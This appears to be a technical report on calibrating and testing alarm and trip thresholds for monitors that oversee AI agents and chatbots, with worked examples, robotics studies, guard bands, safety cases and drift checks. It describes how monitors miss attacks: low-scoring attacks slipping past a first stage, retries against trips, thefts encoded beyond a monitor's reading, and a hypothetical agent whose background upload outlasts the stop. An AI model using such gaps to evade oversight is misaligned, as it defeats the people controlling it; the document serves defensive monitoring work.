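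Software agents can do irreversible harm in a single step, for instance by sending money, emailing private records or deleting files that have no backup. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models such an act as instantaneous and assumes that monitoring doesn't change how often it occurs. If it occurs at an average rate Λ (lambda), the chance of at least one in a period T is:

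1 − e^(−ΛT)

If an agent commits one bad act per 1,000 hours on average and monitoring doesn't change that rate, the chance of at least one in 100 hours is 9.5%, however many monitors are watching. Monitoring does change how often bad bank transfers go through if the software holds each transfer until a monitor has checked it. For irreversible actions, a company needs a trip that stops the action before it runs, or it has to take the action away from the agent, because an alarm afterwards can only help limit the consequences.

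### How much warning robot monitors give

Robot studies offer some of the best measurements of warning time because researchers can replay a failure. *CheckVLA* (2026) counts an alarm as timely only if a repair can begin before the last moment when at least one tested repair would still work, so the deadline depends on which repairs are available.

*RESCUE* returned simulated robots to many points in their failed runs and tried again from each. For one robot-control model, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. Adding a second option, a scripted manoeuvre in which the robot paused, usually released the object and backed away, raised the number to 34. The last point with at least an even chance of success typically came around step 64 of 220, but one monitor's alarms on failing runs came at step 133 on average. The monitor's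 timing was only part of the problem, since alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

*RESCUE* also calculates how many false alarms a monitor can afford if every alarm restarts the task:

break-even false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × d × saving per caught failure / cost of a false alarm

Here p is the share of runs that fail (13.7% for the monitor above), and d is the share of failures the monitor catches (87.9%). Each caught failure saved the equivalent of 0.09 restarts and each false alarm wasted 1.24, so the break-even false-alarm rate was 1.0%. The actual rate was 7.25%, so the monitor wasted more than it saved. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would break even at only 2.0% to 3.3%. These figures count only time and restarts, so a monitor that prevented injury or theft could be worthwhile with many more false alarms.

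An early alarm is easy to achieve if false alarms don't matter. Liu and colleagues compared alarm times with a vision-language model's estimates of when each failure began. The false-alarm rates below follow from the accuracy and detection figures they report for two robot-control models, π0 and OpenVLA.

| Monitor and robot model | Failures caught | Average alarm time, as a share of the run | False alarms on successful runs |
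|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger on π0 | 99% | 12% before the failure began | 93% |
| ReAP on π0 | 78% | 4.5% before | 5% |
| ReAP on OpenVLA | 81% | 8% before | 27% |
| FIPER on OpenVLA | 68% | 49% after | 7% |

Diff-DAgger gave the earliest warnings in the table, but it raised an alarm on nearly every run. The average times also leave out the failures each monitor missed.

A monitor that scores single steps accurately can still raise too many alerts for people to review. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe on OpenVLA's internal activity. Within failed runs, the probe had a 97% chance of scoring a step shortly before the failure above a step from another part of the run. At the chosen threshold, it still averaged 3.3 warnings per run when the camera images were unaltered. Some of those warnings may have been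 correct, because OpenVLA often failed on unaltered images too. But even correct warnings interrupt a reviewer, so a company should count alerts per session before it chooses a threshold.

### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

A trip can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's database to a new server and deletes each original record after copying it. If a trip ends the session halfway through, neither server has a complete database.

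*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes according to what someone can undo afterwards:

- Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.
- Actions with an exact reverse, such as renaming a file.
- Actions that need compensation at some cost, such as placing an order that carries a cancellation fee.
- Irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

A better model or planner can't make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. Before the session starts, the company therefore has to prepare a way to stop the agent safely. In the database example, the agent should keep the originals until the whole copy is complete, so that the software can stop it at any point during the copying and discard the partial copy.

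A safe stop generally means the software withdraws the agent's permissions, completes or reverses any operation that would corrupt data if it ended halfway, and saves a record for the reviewer. The agent shouldn't do this clean-up itself, because the trip fired on suspicion that the agent was causing harm.

### When a tripped system may restart

The simplest restart is to return the agent to an earlier checkpoint and retry. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) found that a plain retry rescued only 16% of the runs its checks flagged. In a smaller test with five kinds of deliberately introduced fault, retrying after an alarm fixed only the kind where the agent had drifted from its goal.

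Repeated restarts also help attackers. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the trip, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts and resuming only after the problem is resolved and someone has renewed the system's authority to act. In Example A, the system would resume only after a reviewer has found out why the score rose and dealt with any harm already done.

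A trip on a running rate needs extra care because it may lower the rate without fixing the cause. In Example B, the trip disables some of the chatbot's functions, which may reduce the number of harmful answers, so a lower count the following week is not enough reason to turn the functions back on. The operator could first restore them for a small group of users and audit that group's answers more heavily.

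### How many alerts a reviewer can handle

The daily number of alerts depends on the traffic N, the share of sessions that are harmful b, the share of harmful sessions that reach the alarm D, and the false-alarm rate F:

alerts per day = N × (b × D + (1 − b) × F)

Suppose the company in Example A handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the alarm catches 97% of those. That gives about ten correct alerts a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% adds 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 100 is correct. One reviewer is on duty at all times and needs five minutes per alert, so the company can review at most 288 alerts a day.

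| False-alarm rate | Alerts per day | Share that are correct | Reviewer's load | 95% of decisions made within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,010 | 1.0% | 351% | no limit, because the queue keeps growing |
| 0.25% | 260 | 3.7% | 90% | 2.5 hours |
| 0.2% | 210 | 4.6% | 73% | 55 minutes |
| 0.134% | 144 | 6.8% | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 0.05% | 60 | 16% | 21% | 19 minutes |

To keep the response within 30 minutes, the company can allow 144 alerts a day, or 0.144% of all sessions. It can find the matching threshold without labelled cases by scoring 50,000 recent sessions and setting the alarm at the 72nd-highest score. If traffic doubles, the company has to hire another reviewer or raise the threshold.

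Labels are still needed to measure how many alerts were correct, and reviewers can easily get them wrong. A reviewer who stops a session before any damage may label the alert a false alarm because nothing happened. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, points out that an alarm isn't false just because the failure was prevented. The reviewer should base the label on what the agent was about to do.

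The capacity calculation can also put the alarm above the trip. With an allowance for distribution shift, the trip in Example A was about 0.35, low enough to catch quiet thefts. If the 72nd-highest score is 0.6, the company can't review all the alerts from an alarm set below the trip. If 2% of harmless sessions reach 0.35, the software would stop 2,000 of them every day.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

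Two-stage review can reduce that load. A cheap monitor scores every session and pauses any that reaches 0.35. A larger, more expensive model then reads the paused session and lets it continue or keeps it paused for a human reviewer. The pause acts as the trip, so the automatic action now comes before human review. The reviewer has time to think because the agent can do nothing while paused.

If the larger model holds back 5% of the 2,000 harmless sessions and 98% of the harmful ones, the reviewer receives about 110 alerts a day, a load of 38%. If the cheap check costs 0.1 cents and the expensive one 10 cents, the company pays about $300 a day, compared with $10,000 for running the expensive check on everything. About 100 harmless users a day would still have to wait for the reviewer.

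The company has to measure the 5% on sessions that the cheap monitor has paused. These sessions look more suspicious than ordinary traffic, so the larger model will probably make more mistakes on them.

A second check also adds misses. If the first monitor misses 1% of harmful sessions and the larger model wrongly clears 2% of the rest, together they miss about 3%. The increase can be much larger with real monitors. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, ReAP's two components monitored 75 failed and 75 successful robot runs. Accepting an alarm from either component caught 62 failures and produced 21 false alarms. Requiring an alarm from both reduced the false alarms to six but caught only 41 failures.

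The company should therefore calibrate the two stages as a single monitor. If it makes no allowance for shift, the two stages together may miss at most four of the 200 harmful calibration sessions. The larger model can't catch harmful sessions that the first stage misses, because it never receives them. An attack that scores 0.2 on the first stage, for example, reaches neither the larger model nor the reviewer.

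Separate equipment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. At the Buncefield oil depot in Britain, a faulty level sensor kept a tank's high-level alarm from sounding. Akintoye and Harrow report that an independent switch that should then have stopped the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

### The final thresholds for Example B

The trip in Example B is now 21 finds a week, to allow for auditors who find only 60% of harmful answers. Normal weeks average 15 finds, so an alarm at 18 would sound in 25% of normal weeks, or about 13 times a year.

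Reading 18 answers at five minutes each would take only an hour and a half, but reviewers would get used to finding nothing wrong. The alarm would also give little warning, because it is only three finds below the trip and chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about four. The operator could require two weeks in a row at 18 or more, which happens by chance in about 6% of pairs of normal weeks, but this would delay the alarm by a week.

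Auditing 200,000 answers a week instead of 50,000 leaves room for both an alarm and a trip threshold, because the gap between the number of finds in a normal week and the number that causes a trip grows from six to 42.

| Answers audited per week | Alarm at | False alarms in normal weeks | Trip at | False trips in normal weeks | Chance of missing a week at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 18 finds | 1 in 4 | 21 finds | 1 in 12 | 3.5% |
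| 200,000 | 80 finds | 1 in 128 | 102 finds | about 1 in 2 million | 4.3% |

With the larger sample, false alarms occur in normal weeks about once every two and a half years. If the auditors find only 60% of harmful answers, the alarm at 80 corresponds to a true rate of 0.67 harmful answers per 1,000, and the trip at 102 corresponds to 0.85. Both are below the limit of 1.

These thresholds don't allow for growth in the rate while the auditors count. Suppose the rate can rise by 0.05 per 1,000 each week, which adds six finds, and the operator needs a week to audit the sample and disable the functions. Under the growth-rate rule, the calculation starts from 114 finds instead of the 120 expected at the limit, which lowers the trip from 102 to 97. At that growth rate, the average count would take nearly three weeks to climb from the alarm to the trip, long enough for someone to read the answers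 and find the cause. If the rate jumped past both thresholds within one week, the alarm would give no warning, and the operator would have to rely on the trip.

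## Testing the thresholds before deployment

The people who compute a threshold also choose its assumptions, so a check on the same data will tend to confirm them. A fairer test uses cases that played no part in the calculation, and preferably a different team runs it. In Example A, the proposal is a trip at 0.35, the lowest of the 200 harmful calibration scores. The company can test it in four steps:

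1. Freeze the monitor, the threshold and the pass mark.
2. Run the monitor on new cases, grouped as they will occur in use.
3. Run it on kinds of cases left out of calibration.
4. Set off the trip on purpose and measure how long the harm continues.

### Freezing the threshold and choosing the cases

Freezing the monitor and its threshold before the test prevents the company from adjusting and retesting until it gets a pass. Suppose a bad monitor has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the company tests it up to five times, making small changes in between, the chance of at least one lucky pass rises to about 23%. Before the test, the company should therefore write down the monitor's version, the threshold, what counts as one case and how many misses it will accept. Under ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for testing laboratories, the laboratory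 and its customer should likewise agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement, because a result that passes under one rule can fail under a stricter one.

Test cases can overlap with earlier data without anyone noticing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested monitors on four benchmarks and found that 207 of the 969 requests in one test set also appeared in the training set. Leaving those requests out barely changed the results, but a company can't assume the same would be true of its own data.

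Tests should count as one case whatever a single alarm would interrupt. Repeated attempts at one task, like the steps of a session, give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, so the choice of unit can change its measured performance. On a benchmark of planted instructions, at the 5% false-alarm setting, a monitor that read only the visible text caught five of 14 harmful cases when a case was one attempt, and two of 38 when a case was ten attempts.

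### The three gates

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* asks three questions about each monitor:

- **Enough data:** can the calibration cases identify a threshold with few false alarms?
- **Separation:** do harmful cases stand out at that threshold?
- **Carry-over:** does the false-alarm rate stay within its target on new cases?

The table shows results for monitors that read a language model's internal activity. AUROC, the usual summary of a monitor's quality, is the chance that the monitor scores a random target case above a random non-target case. The study set thresholds to allow at most 5% or 10% false alarms, each with 95% confidence.

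| What the monitor predicts | Independent non-target cases for calibration | AUROC | Target cases caught at 5% / 10% | False alarms in test at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.94 | 50% / 65% | 2.0% |
| A model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.93 | 72% / 78% | 8.7% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.80 | 5% / 53% | 18.7% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

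The web-agent monitor failed for lack of data. It had 23 independent calibration cases, but needed 59 for a 5% target and 29 for a 10% target. The study therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as "0% false alarms" would be misleading, because the monitor had no threshold to trigger an alarm. The shortage was easy to overlook because the test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, but those steps came from a small number of task templates, only 28 of which had a harmless run.

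The monitors for high-stakes requests and refusals did not separate the cases they were meant to catch from other cases well enough. Both met the false-alarm target, but neither caught the required 80% of those cases. Adding the visible text raised detection of high-stakes requests to 64% and 74%, which was still too low. The 80% requirement was the study's own choice, and another operator might accept less. A second monitor for planted instructions did worse, catching none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% setting despite an AUROC of 0.92 across single runs.

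The main monitor for planted instructions also raised more false alarms in the test than calibration had indicated. Its 10% threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which gave an upper bound of 8.92% on the false-alarm rate. In the test, 14 of 75 harmless attempts set off alarms, a rate of 18.67%, which is more than twice that bound. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The two sets contained different user tasks, but the study doesn't establish which difference between the sets caused the higher rate.

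No monitor passed all three gates, so the study shows that the gates can reject a weak claim, but not what a successful monitor looks like. The planted-instruction test covered one agent model and one kind of attack, and it had 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum set in advance. The study therefore labelled the evidence insufficient instead of adding cases after seeing the results.

In Example A the hard limit is on misses, so the first and last questions apply to harmful sessions. The company needs enough harmful sessions to support a 5% miss rate, and the rate has to hold on new harmful sessions. Separation then means that harmless sessions rarely reach the trip threshold.

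### The guard band

Suppose the company tests the trip on 200 new harmful sessions and approves it if the monitor misses no more than 5% of them, or ten sessions. ILAC calls this rule "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". A monitor whose true miss rate is exactly 5% would pass 58% of the time. With 800 sessions it would pass 54% of the time, and the figure approaches 50% as the sample grows. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate for a monitor at the limit is still about as likely to fall above the limit as below it.

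In *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove this result for factories whose customers approve a production process if its capability index reaches a fixed value, often 1.33. The index measures how comfortably the products stay within tolerance. They found that for 7.8% of 880 measured dimensions of manufactured parts, resampling the same measurements would reverse the decision more than 20% of the time.

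The remedy is a guard band, an extra amount by which the test result has to beat the limit. For a quantity that must stay low, such as a miss rate, the rule is:

test result ≤ limit − κ/√n, where κ = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

Here n is the number of test cases, and σ (sigma) measures how much the result scatters before dividing by √n. The approver chooses α (alpha), the acceptable chance that something exactly at the limit will pass. Φ⁻¹ turns that chance into a number of standard deviations, which is 1.645 when α is 5%. When a quantity must be above its limit, the approver adds the guard band to the limit. In Jiang and Yang's example, a customer measures 32 parts and σ is about 1.00, so the guard band is 1.645/√32 = 0.29 and the index has to reach 1.62 instead of 1.33. They use 1.62 to show how much risk goes unnoticed under the usual rule, and don't recommend that every customer adopt it.

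For a miss rate at the 5% limit, σ is √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218. With 200 sessions, the guard band is 1.645 × 0.218/√200, or 2.5 percentage points. That lowers the pass mark to just under 2.5%, which allows four misses. The exact binomial calculation also allows four.

| Harmful sessions in the test | Guard band | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 5% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 2.5% |
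|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 10 | 58% | 99% |
| 200 | 2.5 points | 4 | 2.6% | 44% |
| 800 | none | 40 | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 800 | 1.3 points | 29 | 4% | 98% |

The last column shows that, with 200 sessions, the guard band would reject more than half of the monitors that miss only half as much as the limit allows. A company can avoid this with a larger test or a lower trip. A trip at the fifth-lowest of 200 calibration scores, the highest that high-probability control allows, has only a 50% chance of passing an equally strict test on 200 new sessions, even if nothing has shifted. It passes if at least five of the nine lowest scores in the two sets combined come from calibration sessions, and either set is equally likely to supply most of those nine. The proposed trip at 0.35, the lowest calibration score, would pass about 97% of the time. Lowering the trip to allow for shift therefore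 also makes the test easier to pass, as long as no shift has used up that allowance.

The right α depends on how serious each mistake is. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) widens the guard band when a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection. As a rough guide, if a wrong approval is 19 times as bad, an approver should accept up to a 1-in-20 chance that the monitor is over the limit, and if it is 99 times as bad, up to a 1-in-100 chance. With α at 1%, the company could accept at most three misses in 200 instead of four.

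A guard band can also make a bad monitor more likely to pass if it is added on the wrong side of the limit. Police add one above the speed limit so that they ticket only drivers they are confident were speeding. If a company likewise rejected a monitor only when the test clearly showed a violation, it would accept up to 15 misses in 200. A monitor with a true miss rate of 7.5%, which is 1.5 times the limit, would then pass more than half the time.

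The test plan should also state which criteria have a guard band. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives an example from a system tested underground. Random guessing would name a class that was no longer present 55.8% of the time, and the study set a ceiling of half that rate, 27.9%, for such errors. The paper notes that its other main criterion compares an estimate with the threshold and has no guard band. Halving the chance rate is simple, but unlike κ/√n, it does not account for the number of test cases.

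### Testing on cases left out of calibration

A random split of the calibration data gives a test set that resembles the calibration set, so it can't show whether the allowance for shift is large enough. The company should hold back whole customer groups, task templates and attack methods from calibration and use them for testing. In Xiao's email experiment, false alerts on test replies appeared only after the templates and email formats changed.

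For Example A, testers could stage payroll thefts in the accountants' software and run them through the frozen monitor. They should report results for each group of cases separately, because an average can hide a group on which the monitor does badly. At the 5% setting, the text-reading monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* raised false alarms on 2.7% of all harmless cases but on 14.3% of those set in the messaging program Slack. Results from small groups support only weak claims, however. Even if the trip catches 20 out of 20 staged payroll thefts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence.

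A failed test is useful, but the company can test on each group only once. If it uses the accountants' sessions to lower the trip from 0.35 to 0.25, those sessions become calibration data, and the company needs another unseen group to test the new threshold.

In Example B, the main uncertainty is whether auditors find at least 60% of harmful answers in the new languages. The operator can test this by hiding 100 known harmful answers in an audit sample. The auditors would have to find at least 69 of them to support the 60% figure under the guard-band rule. The hidden answers should be as subtle as real ones, or the test will overstate the auditors' detection rate.

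### Testing from the crossing to the completed stop

An accurate monitor can still fail to prevent harm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites earlier work in which a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful when its alarms led to interventions, but doesn't measure the effect of interventions itself. A company therefore needs to test separately what happens after a score crosses the threshold.

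In Example A, the hard limit on exports was 1,000 copied records and the trip was at 700, assuming that an agent copies 20 records a second and the software stops it within 15 seconds. Testers can have an agent copy dummy records at that rate to a server they control and count the records that arrive. The test should end when the last record arrives, because the software might report a session as closed while an upload continues in the background.

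Suppose 58 of 59 test runs end with at most 1,000 records, but one ends with 1,340. In that run, the agent kept copying for 32 seconds after the trip because it had started a separate upload process that the software didn't stop. The company should fix the fault and run 59 new tests, because discarding only the bad run would hide the kind of failure the tests are meant to find. If all 59 new runs stay within 1,000 records, the company has a 95/95 bound for the stop under the tested conditions.

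The test conditions should include overload and monitor failures. Testers can set off many trips at once, delay the monitor's scores, or switch the monitor off to check whether agents pause or carry on unsupervised. Testers should also stop an agent halfway through a database transfer and check that the customer's data is still usable.

A harmful session can do damage because the monitor misses it or because the software stops it too late. These failures add up, as misses do in a two-stage review, so the simplest approach is to count a staged harmful session as caught only if the software stopped it before the damage occurred.

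The alarm needs the same kind of test. The company can add staged alerts to the reviewers' queue at the busiest time of day, then record how long each decision takes and how many real dangers the reviewers dismiss. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which alerts are staged.

### Rare, severe harm

The strongest objection to this testing is that the worst events are too rare to appear in it. Suppose one harmful session in 1,000 uses a method that always escapes the monitor and does far more damage than the others. A test with 200 harmful sessions has only an 18% chance of including such a session. Even if one appeared, the company would record a single miss, which the pass mark allows.

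More testing soon becomes impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million sessions, the company would need about three million sessions without one. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a typical reliability target for critical systems as less than one failure in a billion hours. Supporting that target by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

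Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the safety of systems such as aircraft controls, distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in its safety. They think random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, give "very low confidence" for critical uses of AI. They also report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from wrong or missing requirements, and never from a failure to build the system as specified. A test against the requirements can't reveal a danger that nobody listed. Guard bands don't help with such dangers either. JCGM (2012), an international guide to judging measurements against limits, notes that unanalysed risks have no relation to measurement uncertainty.

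The objection is right about what a passed test can prove, but testing is still worthwhile because a failed test is strong evidence even with few cases, as the 14 false alarms in 75 showed. For severe harms, a company should separately test every scenario it can think of and treat a single miss as a failure, whatever the average. It should also rely less on the score. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple guards that engineers can check thoroughly. In Example A, the export server could limit each session to 1,000 records. Engineers can verify that limit by examining the code and trying to break it. The limit also works against methods of theft that nobody has thought of, provided the records have no other way out.

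### What a reviewer should find on file

Safety engineers gather the reasons for trusting a system in a safety case, which sets out claims, the evidence for them and the arguments that connect the two. For a trip threshold, the main claim might be that the software stops at least 95% of harmful sessions before the damage occurs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide a pattern for claims about thresholds. It covers how the developer measures the quantity, how uncertainty enters the decision and why the threshold is acceptable. A reviewer of Example A should be able to find the following:

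| Item | Entry for Example A |
|---|---|
| Hard limit and its basis | At most 5% of harmful sessions pass the trip, with the name of whoever accepted 5% and the reasons |
| Unit and monitored variable | One session, and its highest score before the damage |
| Each error term and its source | Sampling error from 200 labelled sessions; an allowance for sessions to become three times as common, with reasons; the measured response time |
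| Judgement margin and who chose it | None beyond the allowance for shift, as decided by a named manager, with reasons |
| Test results | The pass mark and the date it was fixed, results for each group, every failed or repeated test, and the tests of the whole chain |
| Open doubts | Thefts in a code the monitor can't read, with the name of whoever accepted the risk |
| Conditions that void the tests | A new monitor or agent model, new tools, new kinds of customer, faster exports or a heavier load on reviewers |

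The entry for the judgement margin matters even when the margin is zero, because without it a reviewer can't tell whether the margin was left out deliberately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that leading AI companies often include no safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The open doubts follow a practice recommended by Bloomfield and Rushby, who record each doubt as a "defeater", a claim that would undermine the argument if true. The developer must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The practice is meant to counter the tendency to collect only favourable evidence. Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases achieve that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate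 on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues agree that a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. They recommend building the case throughout development. They note that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made along the way, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument.

The conditions that void the tests need the most detail. Lee and colleagues warn that every model update can invalidate earlier evidence, and that an outside supplier may make changes to a model that the system owner can't control. The file should list the exact versions tested and describe what happens when one of them changes. In Example A, the company could keep the old version running until the new one has passed. If the supplier has already replaced the old version, the company could block exports to outside servers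 until the new one passes.

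## Checking that the margin lasts in service

A threshold that passed every test before launch can become wrong if the monitor, the traffic or the auditors change. Any of these can use up the margin without setting off an alarm, so someone has to check for them regularly, as technicians do with reactor instruments.

### As-found and as-left values

In a routine test, a technician applies a known signal to the instrument and records the reading at which it trips, called the as-found value. The technician then resets the instrument if necessary, and its setting at the end of the test is the as-left value. In the pressure example, the nominal trip setpoint is 960.6 psig. Babcock & Wilcox allow the as-left value to differ from this setpoint by up to 5.5 psi in either direction, and the as-found value by up to 15.1 psi.

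| Trip found at | Status of the channel | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 955.1 to 966.1 psig | Operable | Record the value |
| Outside that range, but within 945.5 to 975.7 psig | Operable | Reset it to within 5.5 psi of 960.6 |
| Above 975.7 psig | Inoperable | Reset it and evaluate whether it still works properly |
| Below 945.5 psig | Inoperable | Reset it and evaluate whether it still works properly |

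A channel that trips below 945.5 psig acts early, which still protects the reactor. But it fails the test because it has moved further than the setpoint calculation assumed, and it may move as far in the dangerous direction next time. Babcock & Wilcox's table calls this channel inoperable, which conflicts with their main text, where a channel outside the as-found tolerance but on the safe side of the limit is "operable, but degraded". NRC staff want the plant to evaluate any channel found outside its two-sided band before returning it to service.

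Plants also keep the results of every test. An instrument that was 6, 7 and 8 psi high at three successive tests passed each time, but together the results show that it always drifts upwards, which was not assumed in the calculation.

### Tight tests and generous allowances

The as-found tolerance of 15.1 psi is less than half the 31.4 psi of channel uncertainty used to place the setpoint, because Babcock & Wilcox leave the 27.5 psi environmental term out of the test tolerance. If a plant used 31.4 psi as its pass mark, an instrument found at 985 psig would pass even though it had moved 24.4 psi, about 1.6 times the as-found tolerance. The reactor would still be protected, because 985 psig is below the limiting trip setpoint of 1,015.6 psig, but nobody would investigate the fault until it had grown.

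According to a footnote in the ISA standard, which NRC quotes, test tolerances should generally be small so that they don't mask a fault, but the uncertainty allowance should generally be large so that it doesn't understate the distance the trip needs from the analytical limit.

The same distinction helps with an old dispute about drift. Suppose a manufacturer states that an instrument drifts by up to 0.25% of its span in six months, and the plant tests it only every 24 months. NRC describes long discussions over which of two calculations should apply to the four periods:

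- added linearly: 4 × 0.25% = 1.0%
- by root-sum-square: √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5%

On the pressure channel's 1,100 psi span, these come to 11 psi and 5.5 psi. Babcock & Wilcox use the root-sum-square because they assume that drift is random, so a rise in one period doesn't help predict the next. If the instrument keeps drifting in the same direction, the linear sum is right. Past as-found values can show which assumption fits. Until they do, the ISA footnote suggests using 1.0% in the uncertainty allowance and 0.5% in the test tolerance. An instrument found 0.8% off would then fail its test, even though the uncertainty allowance covers that much drift.

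For AI monitors, the linear sum is usually the safer assumption, since a customer base tends to grow in one direction and attackers tend to learn. In Example A, the company allowed for quiet thefts to rise from 7% of harmful sessions to 21%. Suppose their share changes by up to 1.5 percentage points a month. If every change is a rise, the allowance lasts about nine months. If rises and falls are independent, the root-sum-square calculation gives more than seven years. A company that relies on the seven-year figure to schedule its next check could be over its limit for years.

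### Replaying known sessions

For an AI monitor, a fixed set of stored sessions takes the place of the technician's known signal. In Example A, the company could replay the 200 harmful calibration sessions through the live monitor every week. If a session's score changes by at most 0.01 between runs of an unchanged monitor, an as-found tolerance of 0.02 would be reasonable.

If a supplier's update then lowers the scores by 0.05, the session used to set the trip at 0.35 would score 0.30 and pass without a trip. A rise of 0.05 should also fail the test, because it would cause more false trips and show that the monitor in service is no longer the one the company tested.

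The company can detect changes in the monitor by replaying a fixed set of sessions, but it needs data from live use to detect changes in the traffic.

### Input-shift detectors

An input-shift detector compares recent traffic with a stored reference and needs no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on the scores of four safety classifiers. The detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, across all possible scores x, between the share of recent scores at or below x and the same share in the reference. If 70% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 45% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.25.

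Leong took the first 100 or 200 scores as the reference and kept a sliding window of the same size. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams without any shift, recorded the highest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values. The threshold is therefore based on little evidence, because it depends on only the two or three highest values.

In 86.8% of 800 runs covering five kinds of shift, the detector raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the alarm came after 39.7 prompts on average. These shifts were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference was harmless. The test shows that the detector responds to a change in scores, but Leong warns that it doesn't measure whether the classifier has become less accurate.

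Leong found that false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic like a real service's, unless the detector was recalibrated on representative traffic. A company should therefore set the detector's threshold using several weeks of its own ordinary traffic, including weekends and busy periods.

Even a well-calibrated detector would miss the change that matters most in Example A, a drop in the scores of harmful sessions. Only one session in 10,000 is harmful, so if every harmful session got a lower score, the largest gap would change by at most 0.0001. A single comparison of two samples of 100 needs a gap of about 0.19 to flag a change at the 5% level, so the detector in effect monitors harmless traffic.

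A detected shift may also be harmless. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, trained a model of people's incomes on Californian census records and applied it elsewhere. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota, and detecting this difference required labels.

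### Cumulative-sum tests

A cumulative-sum test adds up weak evidence from labelled cases until it justifies an alarm. It suits the auditors in Example B, whose trip threshold assumes that they find at least 60% of harmful answers. The operator can keep checking this after launch by hiding ten known harmful answers a week in the audit sample and keeping a running count:

1. Start at zero.
2. Add one for each hidden answer the auditors miss.
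3. Subtract one for each they find, but never go below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the count reaches eight.

If the success rate falls to 40%, the alarm sounds after an average of about 30 hidden answers, or three weeks. If the rate stays at the normal 80%, a false alarm occurs about once in 280 years. At exactly 60%, the alarm sounds about every 33 weeks, which is tolerable because the margin is used up at that rate. These figures assume that the auditors' results are independent and that the hidden answers are as hard to spot as real ones.

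The floor at zero keeps good results from building up as credit against later misses. Without it, ten weeks at 80% would take the count to about −60. If the success rate then fell to 40%, the alarm would take about 34 weeks to sound instead of three, because the auditors would first have to miss 68 more answers than they found.

Cao's tests work similarly but multiply evidence instead of adding it, and reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. An alarm sounds when the evidence reaches a chosen level A. If the error rate is within its limit, the chance of a false alarm in the first m cases is at most m/A. With A set to one million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 cases is at most 1%.

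Operators often choose the alarm level by simulation instead, aiming for a certain mean run (the average number of cases before a false alarm). Cao tried to set two versions of the test to a mean run of 200,000, calibrating on 400 simulated streams and checking the result on 500 new ones.

| How the test chose which cases to label | Target mean run | Mean run on new streams |
|---|---|---|
| From its own past labels | 200,000 | 153,625 |
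| When the inputs looked unusual | 200,000 | 191,621 |

The first version would raise false alarms about 30% more often than intended. Cao did not compare how quickly the two versions detected harm at these settings, because one had an easier false-alarm target than the other.

### Tests that can be read at any moment

The stated false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test holds only if the operator reads the result once. If an operator runs a separate test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Checking a single test every week as its data accumulate also raises the chance of a false alarm, though by less. An anytime-valid test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within the chosen limit however often the operator checks.

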